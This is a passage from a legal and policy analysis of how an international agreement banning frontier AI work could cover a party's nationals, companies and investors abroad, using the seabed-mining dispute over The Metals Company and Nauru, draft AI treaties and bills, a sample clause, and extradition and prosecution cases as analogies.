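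Members were still discussing the meaning of effective control in July 2026, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026*. If it means owning a company and choosing its directors, Canada has a duty regarding the American subsidiary, because the parent is Canadian. If it means only the legal authority that comes with incorporation, the United States alone controls that subsidiary, and no member is responsible for it.

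### Ties to Canada, Nauru and Tonga

Only American citizens and companies can obtain a US seabed licence, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). The Metals Company met that condition by applying through a US subsidiary.

Its two contracts with the Authority belong to other subsidiaries. Nauru (also called Naoero) sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), and Tonga sponsors Tonga Offshore Mining Limited (TOML). Each contract covers about 75,000 square kilometres, according to Mondaq's *Deepsea Mining Companies Bring Landmark Claims Against The International Seabed Authority*. The American application covers about 65,000 square kilometres and overlaps parts of both areas.

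In June 2025 Nauru and NORI announced a new sponsorship agreement. In a clause that the International Seabed Authority (2026) quoted in a statement to the chamber, Nauru promised not to dispute, oppose or obstruct the American application, or any mining under an American permit, in any international or domestic forum. It may still defend its own rights and reputation. Tonga was negotiating a similar agreement. Greenpeace, which campaigns against seabed mining, says that NORI will also pay Nauru if the American subsidiary mines without the Authority's approval.

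Nauru has therefore promised a company not to obstruct something that the convention arguably obliges it to resist. Nauru can reply that NORI, the company it sponsors, has not applied to the United States, but that defence is weaker if NORI helped its American sister company. Greenpeace told the Authority's members in July 2026 that the American applications were based partly on data NORI had collected under its contract. The equivalent under an AI agreement would be a laboratory in a party passing its test results to an affiliate in N.

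A mining company also needs ships, engineers and investors, and these may come from other member states. An engineer from a member state who operated the collecting machine would be taking part in seabed mining, so Article 139 would cover her. It probably would not cover someone who only bought shares, because it concerns those who carry out the activity and does not mention financing.

### The Authority's inquiry

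When the company announced its plan in March 2025, the Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, warned that any unilateral seabed mining would violate international law. On 21 July 2025 the Council, the Authority's 36-member executive body, asked her to demand information from contractors at risk of breaking their contracts. It also asked the Legal and Technical Commission, an expert panel, to look for possible breaches through "direct or indirect actions" outside the convention's framework.

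All 21 contractors replied that nothing had put them at risk of a breach. NORI and TOML added that the request was unlawful. In March 2026 the Commission asked each of them whether they had done or planned anything that might help someone appropriate seabed minerals outside the convention, whether they had acted inconsistently with their exclusive rights, and whether they had shared exploration data outside their contracts. The Authority says it had received no substantive answer by the 31 May deadline.

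The Council also reminded sponsoring states of their duty of due diligence. It asked the states whose companies the Commission had identified how they would ensure compliance. The request did not extend to Canada, which sponsors neither subsidiary. Nauru, which sat on the Council, replied in June that procedural concerns prevented it from responding to the substance of the request.

The Commission had learned of Nauru's promise from the American application, which the US government had published in redacted form. If N published its developers' licence applications, A could learn about its nationals' involvement in the same way, but N could also keep the applications secret.

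In June 2026 NORI and TOML sued the Authority before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, arguing that the inquiry was unfair. On 18 July the Chamber ordered the Authority to follow due process and to give the companies enough information to answer its questions. It refused to suspend the inquiry and did not rule on whether the companies had broken their contracts, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026).

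Two days later the Council extended NORI's contract for five years. Many delegations wanted to keep the extension separate from the inquiry, and France, Germany and several others stressed that approval would not limit later action. Costa Rica and Chile thought a contractor's compliance record should count in such decisions. Greenpeace warned that companies could read a lack of consequences as permission to mine unilaterally.

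The Authority could eventually cancel the contracts, but that is a weak threat while the American application is pending. The company would lose its rights under the convention but could still get an American permit. Cancellation would also end the Authority's contractual power to question NORI. The threat would be stronger if the company expected to need the Authority later, for instance because a future US government might stop issuing permits.

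The inquiry continues. The Council has given the Commission until the end of the second part of its 2027 session, probably in July, to supply the information the chamber ordered. The company expects the American permitting process to finish by the end of March 2027, so the United States may license the mining before the Authority has finished explaining its questions.

### The American application

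The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) handles these applications under the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980. In January 2026 it published a rule that lets a company apply for exploration and mining together, and the American subsidiary did so the next day. The subsidiary also enlarged its proposed mining area, which had been about 25,000 square kilometres. In May NOAA found that the application met the Act's information requirements.

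The American delegation told the Council in July that the United States had only announced that it had received applications and had taken no position on granting a licence. By the end of September NOAA had certified an exploration application from the company, a step that comes before a licence. Two conservation groups sued, alleging that NOAA had failed to publish the relevant documents, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

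Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that on 9 November the company expected a decision on the combined application by mid-December. Boursorama's *Metals Company prévoit une décision de certification pour la demande consolidée* says the decision concerns certification, so it would not itself allow mining. An industry newsletter by Van Dyke, *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*, quotes a NOAA official promising the first mining permit within twelve months.

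### Whether a non-member is free to mine

The American argument starts from the fact that the United States never joined the convention. In the 1980 Act, Congress declared seabed mining to be one of the freedoms of the high seas, like fishing or laying cables, subject to reasonable regard for other states' interests. President Reagan repeated in 1983 that seabed mining was open to all nations. The United States did join the 1958 Convention on the High Seas, whose list of freedoms is not worded as complete. On this view, when the United States issues a licence, it only regulates what its own citizens do on the seabed and does not claim the seabed as territory.

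The contrary view is that the ban on appropriating the seabed has become customary law, which binds states whether or not they join the convention. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared the international seabed the common heritage of mankind, with American support and no votes against. The Authority now has 172 member states, and its members unanimously reaffirmed its exclusive mandate at the July 2026 meeting. Supporters of the American position can reply that a General Assembly declaration is not a treaty, and that a state is not bound by a custom if it objected consistently while the custom was forming. The United States has defended its freedom to mine since at least 1980.

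No international court has decided the question. Members discussed asking the Seabed Disputes Chamber for an advisory opinion on activities outside the convention. An opinion could clarify what members owe each other when their nationals take part, although it would not bind the United States.

Even if the American argument about mining is right, the United States may not be free to pollute. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that customary law obliges a non-member to prevent harm, exercise due diligence and assess the environmental effects before mining begins. Mining stirs up sediment that can drift beyond the licensed area and cause harm there. By the same reasoning, a state outside an AI agreement might still have a duty to prevent its developers from harming other countries, even if it never accepted the limit on training.

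Even if the United States has the right to license seabed mining, members such as Canada and Nauru have still promised to make their nationals follow the convention. Keeping that promise would not force anyone to break American law, because an American licence permits mining but does not require it.

### A great power outside the agreement

The United States can offer a company much of what it would lose by leaving the convention's system. It has its own courts and capital markets, and the Trump administration wants the minerals for American industry. If American buyers took all the metal, members' refusal to recognise the company's ownership would matter little, but it would matter more if the company needed refineries or customers elsewhere. Legal 500 warns that companies mining under American authority also face risks under other countries' domestic laws. A small non-member state could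 protect a company far less, so members' rules would have more effect there, as with bans on investment and foreign work.

Relying on each state to control its own nationals also gives the most responsibility to governments that may profit from a breach. Nauru has a closer legal link to the company than most members do, and it would gain from unilateral mining if Greenpeace is right. Other members would bear some of the harm, because the American applications overlap about 80,000 square kilometres that the Authority has reserved for its own future mining arm, which is meant to help developing countries take part. Russia and China, among others, raised concerns about this in July, but neither can make Nauru withdraw its promise.

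No general rule bars members from making a private agreement like Nauru's, but the convention forbids them to join agreements that depart from the common heritage principle. The Commission cited that provision when it recommended asking sponsors about their agreements. An AI treaty could explicitly ban the promises in such agreements, declare existing ones void between the parties, and require governments to publish any payment they receive from a foreign developer.

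Three more companies have applied to explore the zone under American law, and nine in total are reportedly in talks with the Trump administration. The Authority's long delay in finishing its rules has probably encouraged them. It has worked on mining regulations since 2014, and 46 countries want a moratorium or a precautionary pause, so a company that stays in the Authority's system still cannot mine commercially. An AI agreement that banned frontier work for many years would frustrate its members' developers in the same way, and a great power that welcomed them would gain their experience as well as their business.

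Members would have less ground to object to an AI licence issued by a great power, N, than they have to an American mining licence. The international seabed belongs to no state, and members can argue that nobody may take its minerals without common consent. A data centre in N is on N's territory, where N has the clearest right to make the rules. With no equivalent of Article 137 to make N's licence itself unlawful, the parties would depend more on controlling their own people, companies and money.

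NORI and TOML delayed the inquiry by challenging its procedure. In its orders of July 2026, the chamber took their complaints seriously because the Authority had given them only general assurances. An AI agreement could avoid some of that delay by setting in advance what notice its inspectorate must give a company, how long the company has to answer, and what happens if it doesn't.

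## What AI treaty drafts and bills say about conduct abroad

The AI treaty drafts and bills published so far would give parties few ways to control their own people, companies and money abroad. Most regulate what happens inside a state and where its chips may go. One US Senate bill, about China, would apply to people based on who they are rather than where they work.

### The draft superintelligence treaty

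Article I of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires each party to prevent the development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions". Article IV bans large training runs and Article VIII bans research that would bring superintelligence closer. Both bans apply to any entity within a party's jurisdiction. None of the fifteen articles mentions nationals abroad, foreign subsidiaries or private investors.

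The word "jurisdiction" might cover some of them anyway. International law lets state A make rules for its nationals everywhere, so A could treat its chief scientist in state N as within its jurisdiction. But the word is not among the twenty terms the draft defines, and another party could take it to mean territory. Article IX supports the narrower meaning, because it directs parties to penalise "domestic researchers and organizations". The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention avoided this doubt by adding a separate duty covering nationals.

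Article VIII(4) is the closest thing to an anti-circumvention clause. It bars parties from assisting banned research, "including by funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing" or supplying chips. Scher and colleagues' commentary gives the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. They want each state to be responsible for stopping its own part. A would therefore have to stop the chief scientist if she stayed in A and worked for N's developer by remote login. If she moved to N, no part of the work would be left in A for it to stop.

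Article VIII(4) also binds only states. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft never requires them to extend the ban on assistance to private people and companies. A pension fund that buys the developer's new shares is funding research, but A itself is not. The commentary suggests that the drafters would want A to stop the fund, and adding one sentence to the article would make that requirement clear.

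Another gap is assistance with a training run, because Article VIII(4) covers only research and Article IV has no matching ban on assistance. A cloud company in A could argue that its subsidiary in N only rents out machines. A would then have to rely on its general promise in Article I not to permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence).

The draft relies on other measures against non-member states. Parties would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or chip-making equipment. If someone still appeared to be building superintelligence, Article XII suggests trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, it allows sabotage and military strikes. A could therefore destroy the data centre in N even though the draft never clearly required A to forbid its own citizens to work there.

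A footnote to the draft raises the more ambitious possibility of governments extending the concept of crimes against humanity to individual researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence at the expense of everyone else. The International Criminal Court can generally try nationals of its member states wherever they acted, and anyone who acted on a member's territory. But the United States and China have not joined the court, so most American and Chinese researchers would fall outside its jurisdiction unless they worked in a member state.

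The American "deemed export" rule, also mentioned in the commentary, requires a company to get a licence before it shares controlled technology with a foreigner, even within the United States. Such a rule could have stopped the developer's deputy chief scientist, a citizen of N, from learning A's methods while he worked in A. But it would burden laboratories in countries like the United States, which depend heavily on foreign researchers and would need licences for many of them.

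### Two British bills

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has drafted an *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. Under the bill, anyone who intentionally or recklessly develops superintelligence, or facilitates its development, could go to prison for life. A company could pay up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

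Section 38 limits these offences to activities in the United Kingdom. Nobody commits one "solely by reason of activities carried out wholly outside the United Kingdom", so the draft does not cover British people who do frontier work in another country. It does cover anyone, including a foreigner, who directs frontier work in Britain from abroad. To decide whether someone did so, a court may look at who approved the funding, assigned the staff or set the technical goals.

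If A had this law, its chief scientist could work in N legally as long as no substantial part of the project took place in A. The cloud company and the pension fund would be at greater risk of prosecution, because facilitation is a separate offence. The company's executives approve the rental contract in A, and the fund's managers send the payment from there. A prosecutor would argue that the facilitation therefore happened in A, and the defence would argue that the relevant activity was the training, which took place entirely in N. Section 38 does not clearly settle this question. Even if the prosecutor won that argument, the fund would be guilty only if it had acted intentionally or with reckless disregard of a substantial risk.

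ControlAI's draft leaves most conduct abroad to diplomacy. It would require the government to seek a worldwide ban and report each year on "cross-border enforcement and evasion risks". It lists what the worldwide agreement should contain, including inspections and measures to persuade other states to join, but the list does not include a duty to control nationals abroad.

The UK's *National Security (State Threats) Bill*, which is not about AI, already contains wording for such a duty. As amended in committee, it would let ministers designate organisations involved in hostile activity for a foreign power. Doing something likely to "materially assist" a designated body's activities in Britain, or activities abroad that harm British safety or interests, would then be a crime punishable by up to 14 years in prison. Assistance includes information, goods, services and money, provided directly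 or through other companies.

The offence applies to conduct wholly outside the United Kingdom only if the person works for the Crown or is a "UK person", a term the bill takes from the National Security Act 2023. It does not otherwise cover foreigners who help the body from abroad.

The bill also makes it a crime to accept, or agree to accept, a benefit from a designated body. Reasonable payment for goods or services is exempt, unless supplying them is an offence. A similar rule in an AI law would let A charge the chief scientist as soon as she signed her employment contract, without proving what she did in N's laboratory.

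Some of the bill would work badly in an AI law. It punishes people who express support for a designated body for a purpose they know, or ought to know, is harmful to the country. The same offence in an AI law could threaten researchers who only argued in public that N's developer should be free to continue.

### Bills in the US Congress

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. It faced long odds in Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary, proposes up to 20 years in prison for anyone who attempts to "violate or circumvent" the bill's bans, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

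Someone could circumvent the bans by moving work to another country or by splitting a large training run into several small ones at home. The summary does not specify which of these the sponsors had in mind. American courts presume that a federal law applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, and general words such as "any person" are usually not enough. A clause meant to cover an American who joins N's developer would therefore need to mention Americans abroad.

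The bill's ban on funding may be more useful. According to a critical article in Reason, a libertarian magazine, the bill forbids anyone to "develop, possess, fund, or deploy" a system with any of six listed traits. One is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. An American fund that paid a foreign developer from New York would be acting at home, so the presumption against applying US law abroad would protect it less than it would protect an engineer working overseas. But the fund would have to find out what the developer's models could do.

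Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" for the new Congress that would cover only AI systems that design and build better ones. It might attract some Republican votes, as he hopes, but it could easily leave out the rule on funding.

Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate in March 2026. It would stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed laws on safety, jobs and the environment. Section 4 would also ban the export of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training AI models at scale, to any country without comparable laws. The ban would cover re-exports between foreign countries and transfers within a single country, so it would still apply after the hardware was first sold.

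It has no rule on Americans or American investment abroad. The cloud company's subsidiary in N could not import new American servers for frontier training, but its engineers could keep the old ones running, and American investors could pay for servers from elsewhere. It is arguable whether renting out machines already in N would count as a transfer.

The export condition is also very demanding. The comparable laws would have to provide for government approval of AI products before release, protection for workers whose jobs AI threatens, and union jobs at data centres. Few countries, even among American allies, would be likely to meet all these requirements when the bill took effect. A treaty with one technical limit would give other governments a clearer and easier way to regain access to chips.

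Senator Josh Hawley's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in January 2025, would amend the federal criminal code to stop "United States persons" from helping to improve AI in China. This stated purpose ties the ban to the person and assumes that the work is abroad, as a duty based on nationality requires.

It is also limited to one country. An American who advanced a Chinese company's models from a laboratory in Singapore would fall outside that purpose, at least on a literal reading. An agreement on frontier work would have to define the banned activity by what the developer does, as the Sanders and Casar bill tries to, and apply the ban to a party's people in every country outside the agreement.

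### A sample clause

The clause below is an illustration, not taken from any treaty or bill. Its first paragraph adapts the wording on conduct abroad from the State Threats Bill. The second uses the American duty on parent companies, and the third limits new funding.

> (1) Each Party shall make it a criminal offence to take part in frontier work, or to do anything likely to materially assist it, if the person knows or ought reasonably to know that they are doing so. The offence shall cover conduct by the Party's nationals wholly outside its territory. A Party may license safety testing whose results go to all the Parties. (2) Each Party shall forbid companies incorporated under its law to do or assist frontier work anywhere. Each company shall take all reasonable steps to prevent any foreign entity it controls from doing or assisting such work. It shall ensure that the entity's contracts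 allow the entity to stop serving customers who do frontier work, report any breach, and refuse income from the breach. (3) Each Party shall forbid its nationals, its companies and anyone on its territory to supply new money to a developer that the Parties have listed for frontier work. New money includes payment for newly issued shares or bonds, loans, and long leases of chips. The ban shall cover money that passes through funds, and shall bind any fund manager who works on the Party's territory.

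The table compares this clause with two of the drafts, if A adopted each in turn.

| Person or company | Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | ControlAI's draft | Sample clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief scientist, a citizen of A in N | Covered only if "jurisdiction" includes nationality | Not covered if the work is all in N | Covered |
| Her deputy, a citizen of N in N | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
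| Cloud subsidiary in N | Can get no new chips from parties without special approval | Not covered, though its parent may be | Covered through its parent |
| Pension fund in A that pays for new shares | Unclear, because the ban on funding binds states | Possibly covered, if it was reckless | Covered |

The chief scientist could hardly claim not to know what her employer was doing. The phrase "ought reasonably to know" is riskier for junior staff. A citizen of A who repairs the cooling system might have guessed that the machines were training a large model, so he would need a published list of the jobs covered.

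The State Threats Bill excuses people who act under a legal obligation, but only if the obligation arises under British law. If A copied this defence unchanged, the chief scientist could not defend herself by citing an order from N not to resign, even though prosecution would be hardest to justify in that case. A could fix this by adding a narrow defence for people who took the job before the ban began and whom N prevents from leaving.

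The second paragraph does not bind the subsidiary, so N has less reason to complain than France had in 1982. If N orders the subsidiary to continue, the parent must still refuse the rent. The parent might then prefer to sell the subsidiary, which the clause would not prevent.

The third paragraph depends on a list, and a developer may register a new company to escape it. The State Threats Bill has a useful answer, since a designation can include other names and bodies that are "for all practical purposes" the same. Ministers can also designate a body urgently, but the designation lapses after 40 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it. In an AI agreement, a temporary listing like this would stop a share sale while the parties examined the evidence. The bill lets a designated body, or anyone affected, apply for removal and then appeal. Investors would need a similar right, because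 a mistaken listing could ruin a company that trains only small models.

### Whether chip controls would be enough

One argument for leaving these duties out is that a developer without chips cannot do much with foreign staff or money. Chips are also easier to control because so few companies make them or the equipment they require. According to Scher and colleagues, TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. Monitoring a few factories is simpler than monitoring thousands of engineers, and it raises none of the objections about personal freedom.

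Time also helps, because AI chips usually last only a few years. If N could not replace its chips, its stock would wear out and become outdated, no matter who worked there.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, also takes chips to be the main threat. He imagines that the NATO countries and China have signed an agreement while some other states keep a small but real capability. In the scenario he considers most typical of a crisis, one of those states obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit, and the parties must decide whether to withdraw. He recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, partly because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. The scenario does not depend on the state hiring researchers from the parties.

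But an export ban does not remove the chips that N already has. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100 chips would need about two years to carry out 10²⁴ operations, the limit in their draft. At the same efficiency, ten thousand would need little more than a day. If the subsidiary in N had that many when the agreement took effect, the developer could exceed the limit within a week, and the parties could stop it only by persuasion, pressure or force. A rule that forbids A's cloud company to profit from the rental is milder than a strike on the data centre, and A could try it much earlier.

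Better methods also weaken chip controls, because they reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. According to Scher and colleagues, that amount has fallen about threefold each year. If this continued for three years, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need about 4 × 10²². Scher and colleagues cite this trend to justify banning research inside the parties. The same reasoning applies to researchers who leave. If the parties stop publishing new methods, N's progress will depend more on recruiting researchers from the parties' recently closed laboratories.

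Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to frontier development. The parties could try to keep this critical group with money as well as rules. In 1994 several governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work, so they would have less reason to sell their skills. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for their plan to monitor researchers' employment. But good pay would not stop researchers who wanted to build superintelligence for its own sake.

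How much a nationality duty adds therefore depends on N's access to chips. If N has few chips and cannot make them, export controls provide most of the restraint. If it has thousands of chips or can make its own, restricting people and money matters much more. China is the obvious example of the second case, since Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it has an emerging chip industry.

### Whether broad duties would keep states out

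A second argument for a narrower agreement is that each added duty gives governments another reason not to join. A state would have to create new crimes, regulate its companies' business abroad and restrict its investors, possibly against the wishes of a friendly government. If the duties on nationals kept out one country with many chips, they would cause more leakage than they prevented.

Finke's criteria for ending an agreement support this. He ranks preserving sovereignty second of four, after accurately judging whether the risk has fallen, and argues that a state with too little freedom to leave is more likely to break the rules. However, he expects governments to care less about sovereignty the more they fear AI, and notes that they accepted nuclear inspections because they took the danger of nuclear war seriously. On this view, a government that refuses to punish its own citizens for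 frontier work abroad may not be worried enough to obey the limit at home either.

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to punish their nationals for violations abroad, and 193 states have still joined. But few governments had citizens who made nerve agents, so the duty was a light burden. A similar duty for AI would mainly burden the countries with the most researchers, investors and cloud companies. The United States and China would bear much of that burden, and the agreement would not work without them. They would also gain the most, because each would want a guarantee that the other was not moving its research to a friendly country.

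Chip controls can deter or offend governments too. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require authorisation for sales to non-members of any chip made with 28-nanometre or newer technology, which includes the processors in ordinary smartphones. Most governments would probably find this rule harder to accept than a law that applies to a few hundred of another country's citizens. The chip rule puts more pressure on them to join, but it also affects people who have nothing to do with frontier AI work.

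The parties could instead start with a narrow clause and add duties later. The draft treaty makes this easy because amendments take effect once its Executive Council agrees, and at first only the United States and China would sit on the Council. Smaller states might dislike this arrangement more than a broad clause they had negotiated themselves. They would be agreeing in advance to whatever the two powers later decided about their citizens and companies, and could leave only after giving twelve months' notice and giving up their large chip clusters.

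An optional protocol would be fairer. The main treaty could contain the paragraph on nationals, which has the firmest legal basis and the closest precedent. The paragraphs on companies and capital could go into a protocol for the states with large cloud companies and financial centres. A party without either would lose little by staying out at first. But companies and funds might then move there, so the protocol would need to require its members to treat such a party as a non-member of the treaty for new investment.

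## Finding, proving and punishing violations abroad

The sample clause would make the chief scientist's job in N a crime under A's law. To punish her, A would have to learn of the job, prove it, take her into custody and show that its courts could try her. N never joined the agreement, so it can obstruct the first three steps without breaking any promise, and A's own courts could reject the fourth.

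### Learning of the work

Nobody involved in the chief scientist's job has a reason to report it, since she and her employer both want it to continue. Foreign bribery has the same problem. *The Detection of Foreign Bribery* (2017), a study by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), examined how 263 schemes came to light. Companies reported their own schemes in 22% of cases, requests for legal help between countries revealed 7%, and whistleblowers revealed 2%. The source was unknown for 55%, so companies' own reports account for about half of the schemes with a known source.

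According to an OECD study (2014), companies that reported themselves had usually found the bribes through internal audits or checks before a merger. Similar checks could reveal that a cloud company's subsidiary was renting machines to the developer, but not what a scientist did after she left her employer in A. N would not ask A for legal help about her either, because her work is legal in N. A would have to look for her itself, and could use four kinds of record.

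| Trace | Where A could find it | What it could show | How to hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | Banks and the tax office in A | Who pays her, and since when | Pay her in N, or through a consulting firm |
| Publications | Papers, patents and conference programmes | Her employer and her subject | Leave foreign staff off papers |
| Cloud accounts | Cloud companies based in the parties | Who logged in, and how much computing a project used | Rent machines from N's own companies |
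| Travel | Airlines and border officers | A move, or repeated visits | Travel through other non-members |

Publications are the easiest place to start. The Hoover Institution traced DeepSeek's researchers from the names on its papers, and A could do the same for any developer that publishes. But a developer that knew A was reading its papers would stop naming A's citizens on them.

Cloud account records would be better evidence where they exist. If the provider's parent company is in A, a court there can order it to produce the records it holds, although N may forbid the provider's subsidiary in N from sending any more.

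None of these records would prove much alone. Someone who flies to N twice a year may be visiting relatives, but if she also receives monthly payments from a consulting firm that has one client, A has a reason to investigate. Matching such records for every citizen would be excessive, so A could limit the matching to people who had access to listed methods, whose names the laboratories would already have recorded.

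### Evidence without N's help

Suppose a former colleague tells A's police where the chief scientist works. The police cannot search the laboratory or force her new colleagues to testify, because their powers stop at N's border. Police normally gather evidence abroad through mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to question witnesses, seize documents or obtain bank records. N has no duty to help unless it has signed a mutual legal assistance treaty. But these treaties usually let a state refuse a request that would harm its essential interests, and many let it refuse if the conduct is legal under its own law.

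A would be left with evidence from its own territory and that of the other parties, which might include messages to friends, tax records, or testimony from a colleague who had come home. Its intelligence agencies might know far more, but governments are often unwilling to reveal in open court how they know something.

This shortage of evidence is another reason for A to copy Australia's law on former defence staff, which makes taking the job without a permit an offence in itself.

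### Extradition and dual criminality

Extradition is the formal handover of a suspect or convicted person to another state. It usually requires the act to be a crime in both states, a rule called dual criminality. N would therefore refuse to extradite the chief scientist even if it had an extradition treaty with A. Many states also refuse to extradite their own nationals, so the deputy would be safe from extradition in N whatever its law said about AI.

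The parties all ban frontier work, so dual criminality would not protect a suspect who visited one of them or changed planes there. But an extradition request can fail because the offence took place outside the requesting state.

Guus Kouwenhoven, a Dutch arms dealer, nearly escaped extradition from South Africa because his crimes took place outside Dutch territory. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in April 2017 of complicity in war crimes during Liberia's civil war and sentenced him to 19 years in prison, according to IOL's *Convicted Dutch war criminal loses appeals, now faces extradition*. South African police arrested him that December. In February 2020 a magistrate refused to extradite him, as DispatchLIVE's *SA is a safe haven for Dutch war criminal, magistrate regretfully rules* (2020) reports. South Africa's law covered offences committed "within the jurisdiction" of the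 requesting state, which the magistrate took to mean within that state's territory.

The High Court disagreed. It held that the Netherlands needed only the right to try Kouwenhoven, which could include the right to try offences committed elsewhere (Legalbrief, *Extradition battle swings against Dutch war criminal*). He lost his two remaining appeals in September 2021 (Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa, *Kouwenhoven v Minister of Police and Others*). By then almost four years had passed since his arrest, although South African prosecutors supported the extradition.

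An AI agreement could remove this argument with one sentence requiring parties to treat the offence, for extradition purposes, as if it had also taken place on the requesting state's territory. Several anti-terrorism treaties contain such a sentence. The parties could also allow trials in the accused's absence, as the Netherlands does. Such a trial would not bring the chief scientist home, but a conviction could stay in force for years while she avoided travelling to any party's territory.

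### Frans van Anraat and Iraq's mustard gas

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, bought more than 1,100 tonnes of thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas, in the United States and Japan between 1984 and 1988. He sold it to Iraq through companies in several countries, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010). After 1984 he was Iraq's only supplier of the chemical. Iraq used mustard gas against Iranian forces and civilians and against its own Kurdish population.

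His trial opened in The Hague in March 2005. He was in custody in the Netherlands, so prosecutors didn't need another state to hand him over. Saddam Hussein had fallen from power two years earlier, so the government that had bought the chemicals could no longer protect him.

The prosecutors charged van Anraat with complicity in genocide and in war crimes. The trial court acquitted him of complicity in genocide because they hadn't proved he knew, when he delivered the chemicals, that Iraq aimed to destroy the Kurdish population, according to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*. It convicted him of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to 15 years in prison. The appeal court raised the sentence to 17 years, and the Dutch Supreme Court reduced it by six months because the proceedings had lasted so long.

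Van Anraat argued that Dutch courts had no jurisdiction because the Netherlands had taken no part in the war. The Supreme Court ruled that the Dutch War Crimes Act gave those courts universal jurisdiction over these crimes, whoever committed them. The European Court of Human Rights rejected his complaint in July 2010.

A prosecutor in A would lack two of the advantages the Dutch had. Van Anraat had supplied goods, and the appeal court could count twenty shipments under three letters of credit, the bank documents that guaranteed payment. A scientist's advice leaves no shipping records. The Dutch could also rely on a crime that many states already recognised, because Iraq had used the gas. A would be prosecuting development, which breaks no general rule of international law. The case against the chief scientist would be simpler in one respect, because A would have to prove only that she knew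 what she was building, not what the developer later meant to do with it.

The first conviction came more than 17 years after the last delivery. The appeal court said it wanted its sentence to warn companies and people who trade in weapons or their raw materials. The sentence may have made later traders more careful, but the trial came too late to affect Iraq's attacks. If prosecuting frontier AI work took as long, the model involved would be obsolete before the verdict.

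### The owners of the toothfish vessels

Spain's criminal case against the Vidal family failed even though the suspects were in Spain and foreign police helped. The family, from Galicia in north-western Spain, ran the fishing company Vidal Armadores. Investigators linked the company to vessels that repeatedly poached Patagonian toothfish in Antarctic waters and sailed under the flags of different countries. In March 2016 Spanish police made arrests in a joint operation with Interpol and Europol, as EU Reporter's *Internationally pursued fishing poachers arrested in Spain* (2016) describes. The suspects were accused of illegal fishing, criminal organisation and money laundering.

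Spain's Supreme Court closed the case in December 2016 for lack of jurisdiction. *The Supreme Court to review the acquittal of the Vidal clan*, by the marine conservation group Oceana, quotes the court as writing that a Spaniard who goes abroad "does not carry a penal code in their backpack". The alleged offence had taken place in international waters. An international convention protects Antarctic marine life, but the court found no sign that the convention's members had meant to make prosecution compulsory. One judge dissented, and Oceana later reported that the court would review the decision.

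According to the fishing news site FiskerForum, the court found Spanish law insufficient because the acts were not a crime where they happened. This condition resembles the dual criminality rule in extradition, but here it protected Spaniards in a Spanish court. If A's criminal law contained the same condition, the chief scientist could use it as a defence, since her work is legal in N. An AI agreement would therefore have to require each party to punish its nationals for frontier work abroad even where local law allows it. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Antarctic convention did not require parties to make violations a criminal offence.

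The Spanish government had more success with fines. In December 2015 the fisheries ministry confirmed penalties of over €17 million against several companies, after a raid in Galicia revealed financial links to four of the vessels. Stop Illegal Fishing's *Vidal Armadores* describes later penalties against the company and its affiliates for helping to manage the ships, which they could do from Spain.

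Sea Shepherd's *Spanish Authorities Levy Massive Fines on Owner of Notorious Poacher ‘F/V Thunder’* puts the Vidal fines at more than €17.8 million and reports a further round against other owners. Six people and six companies also received fishing bans of 5 to 14 years. Sea Shepherd, a campaign group, had pursued the *Thunder* for 110 days before the ship's captain deliberately sank it off West Africa. The crew came ashore in São Tomé and Príncipe, where a court sent the captain and two crew members to prison for three years.

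Spanish police valued the family's Antarctic catch at €86 million, according to Oceana's *The Supreme Court allows pirating on the high seas to go unpunished* (2017). The fines came to about a fifth of that. If the estimate is right, the business could have paid them and still made a profit, depending on what it had spent on ships and crews. The bans on future fishing may have hurt more. An administrative penalty under an AI agreement would likewise need to exceed what a company could earn from the developer, or take away a licence it needs for its other business.

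### How often states punish bribery abroad

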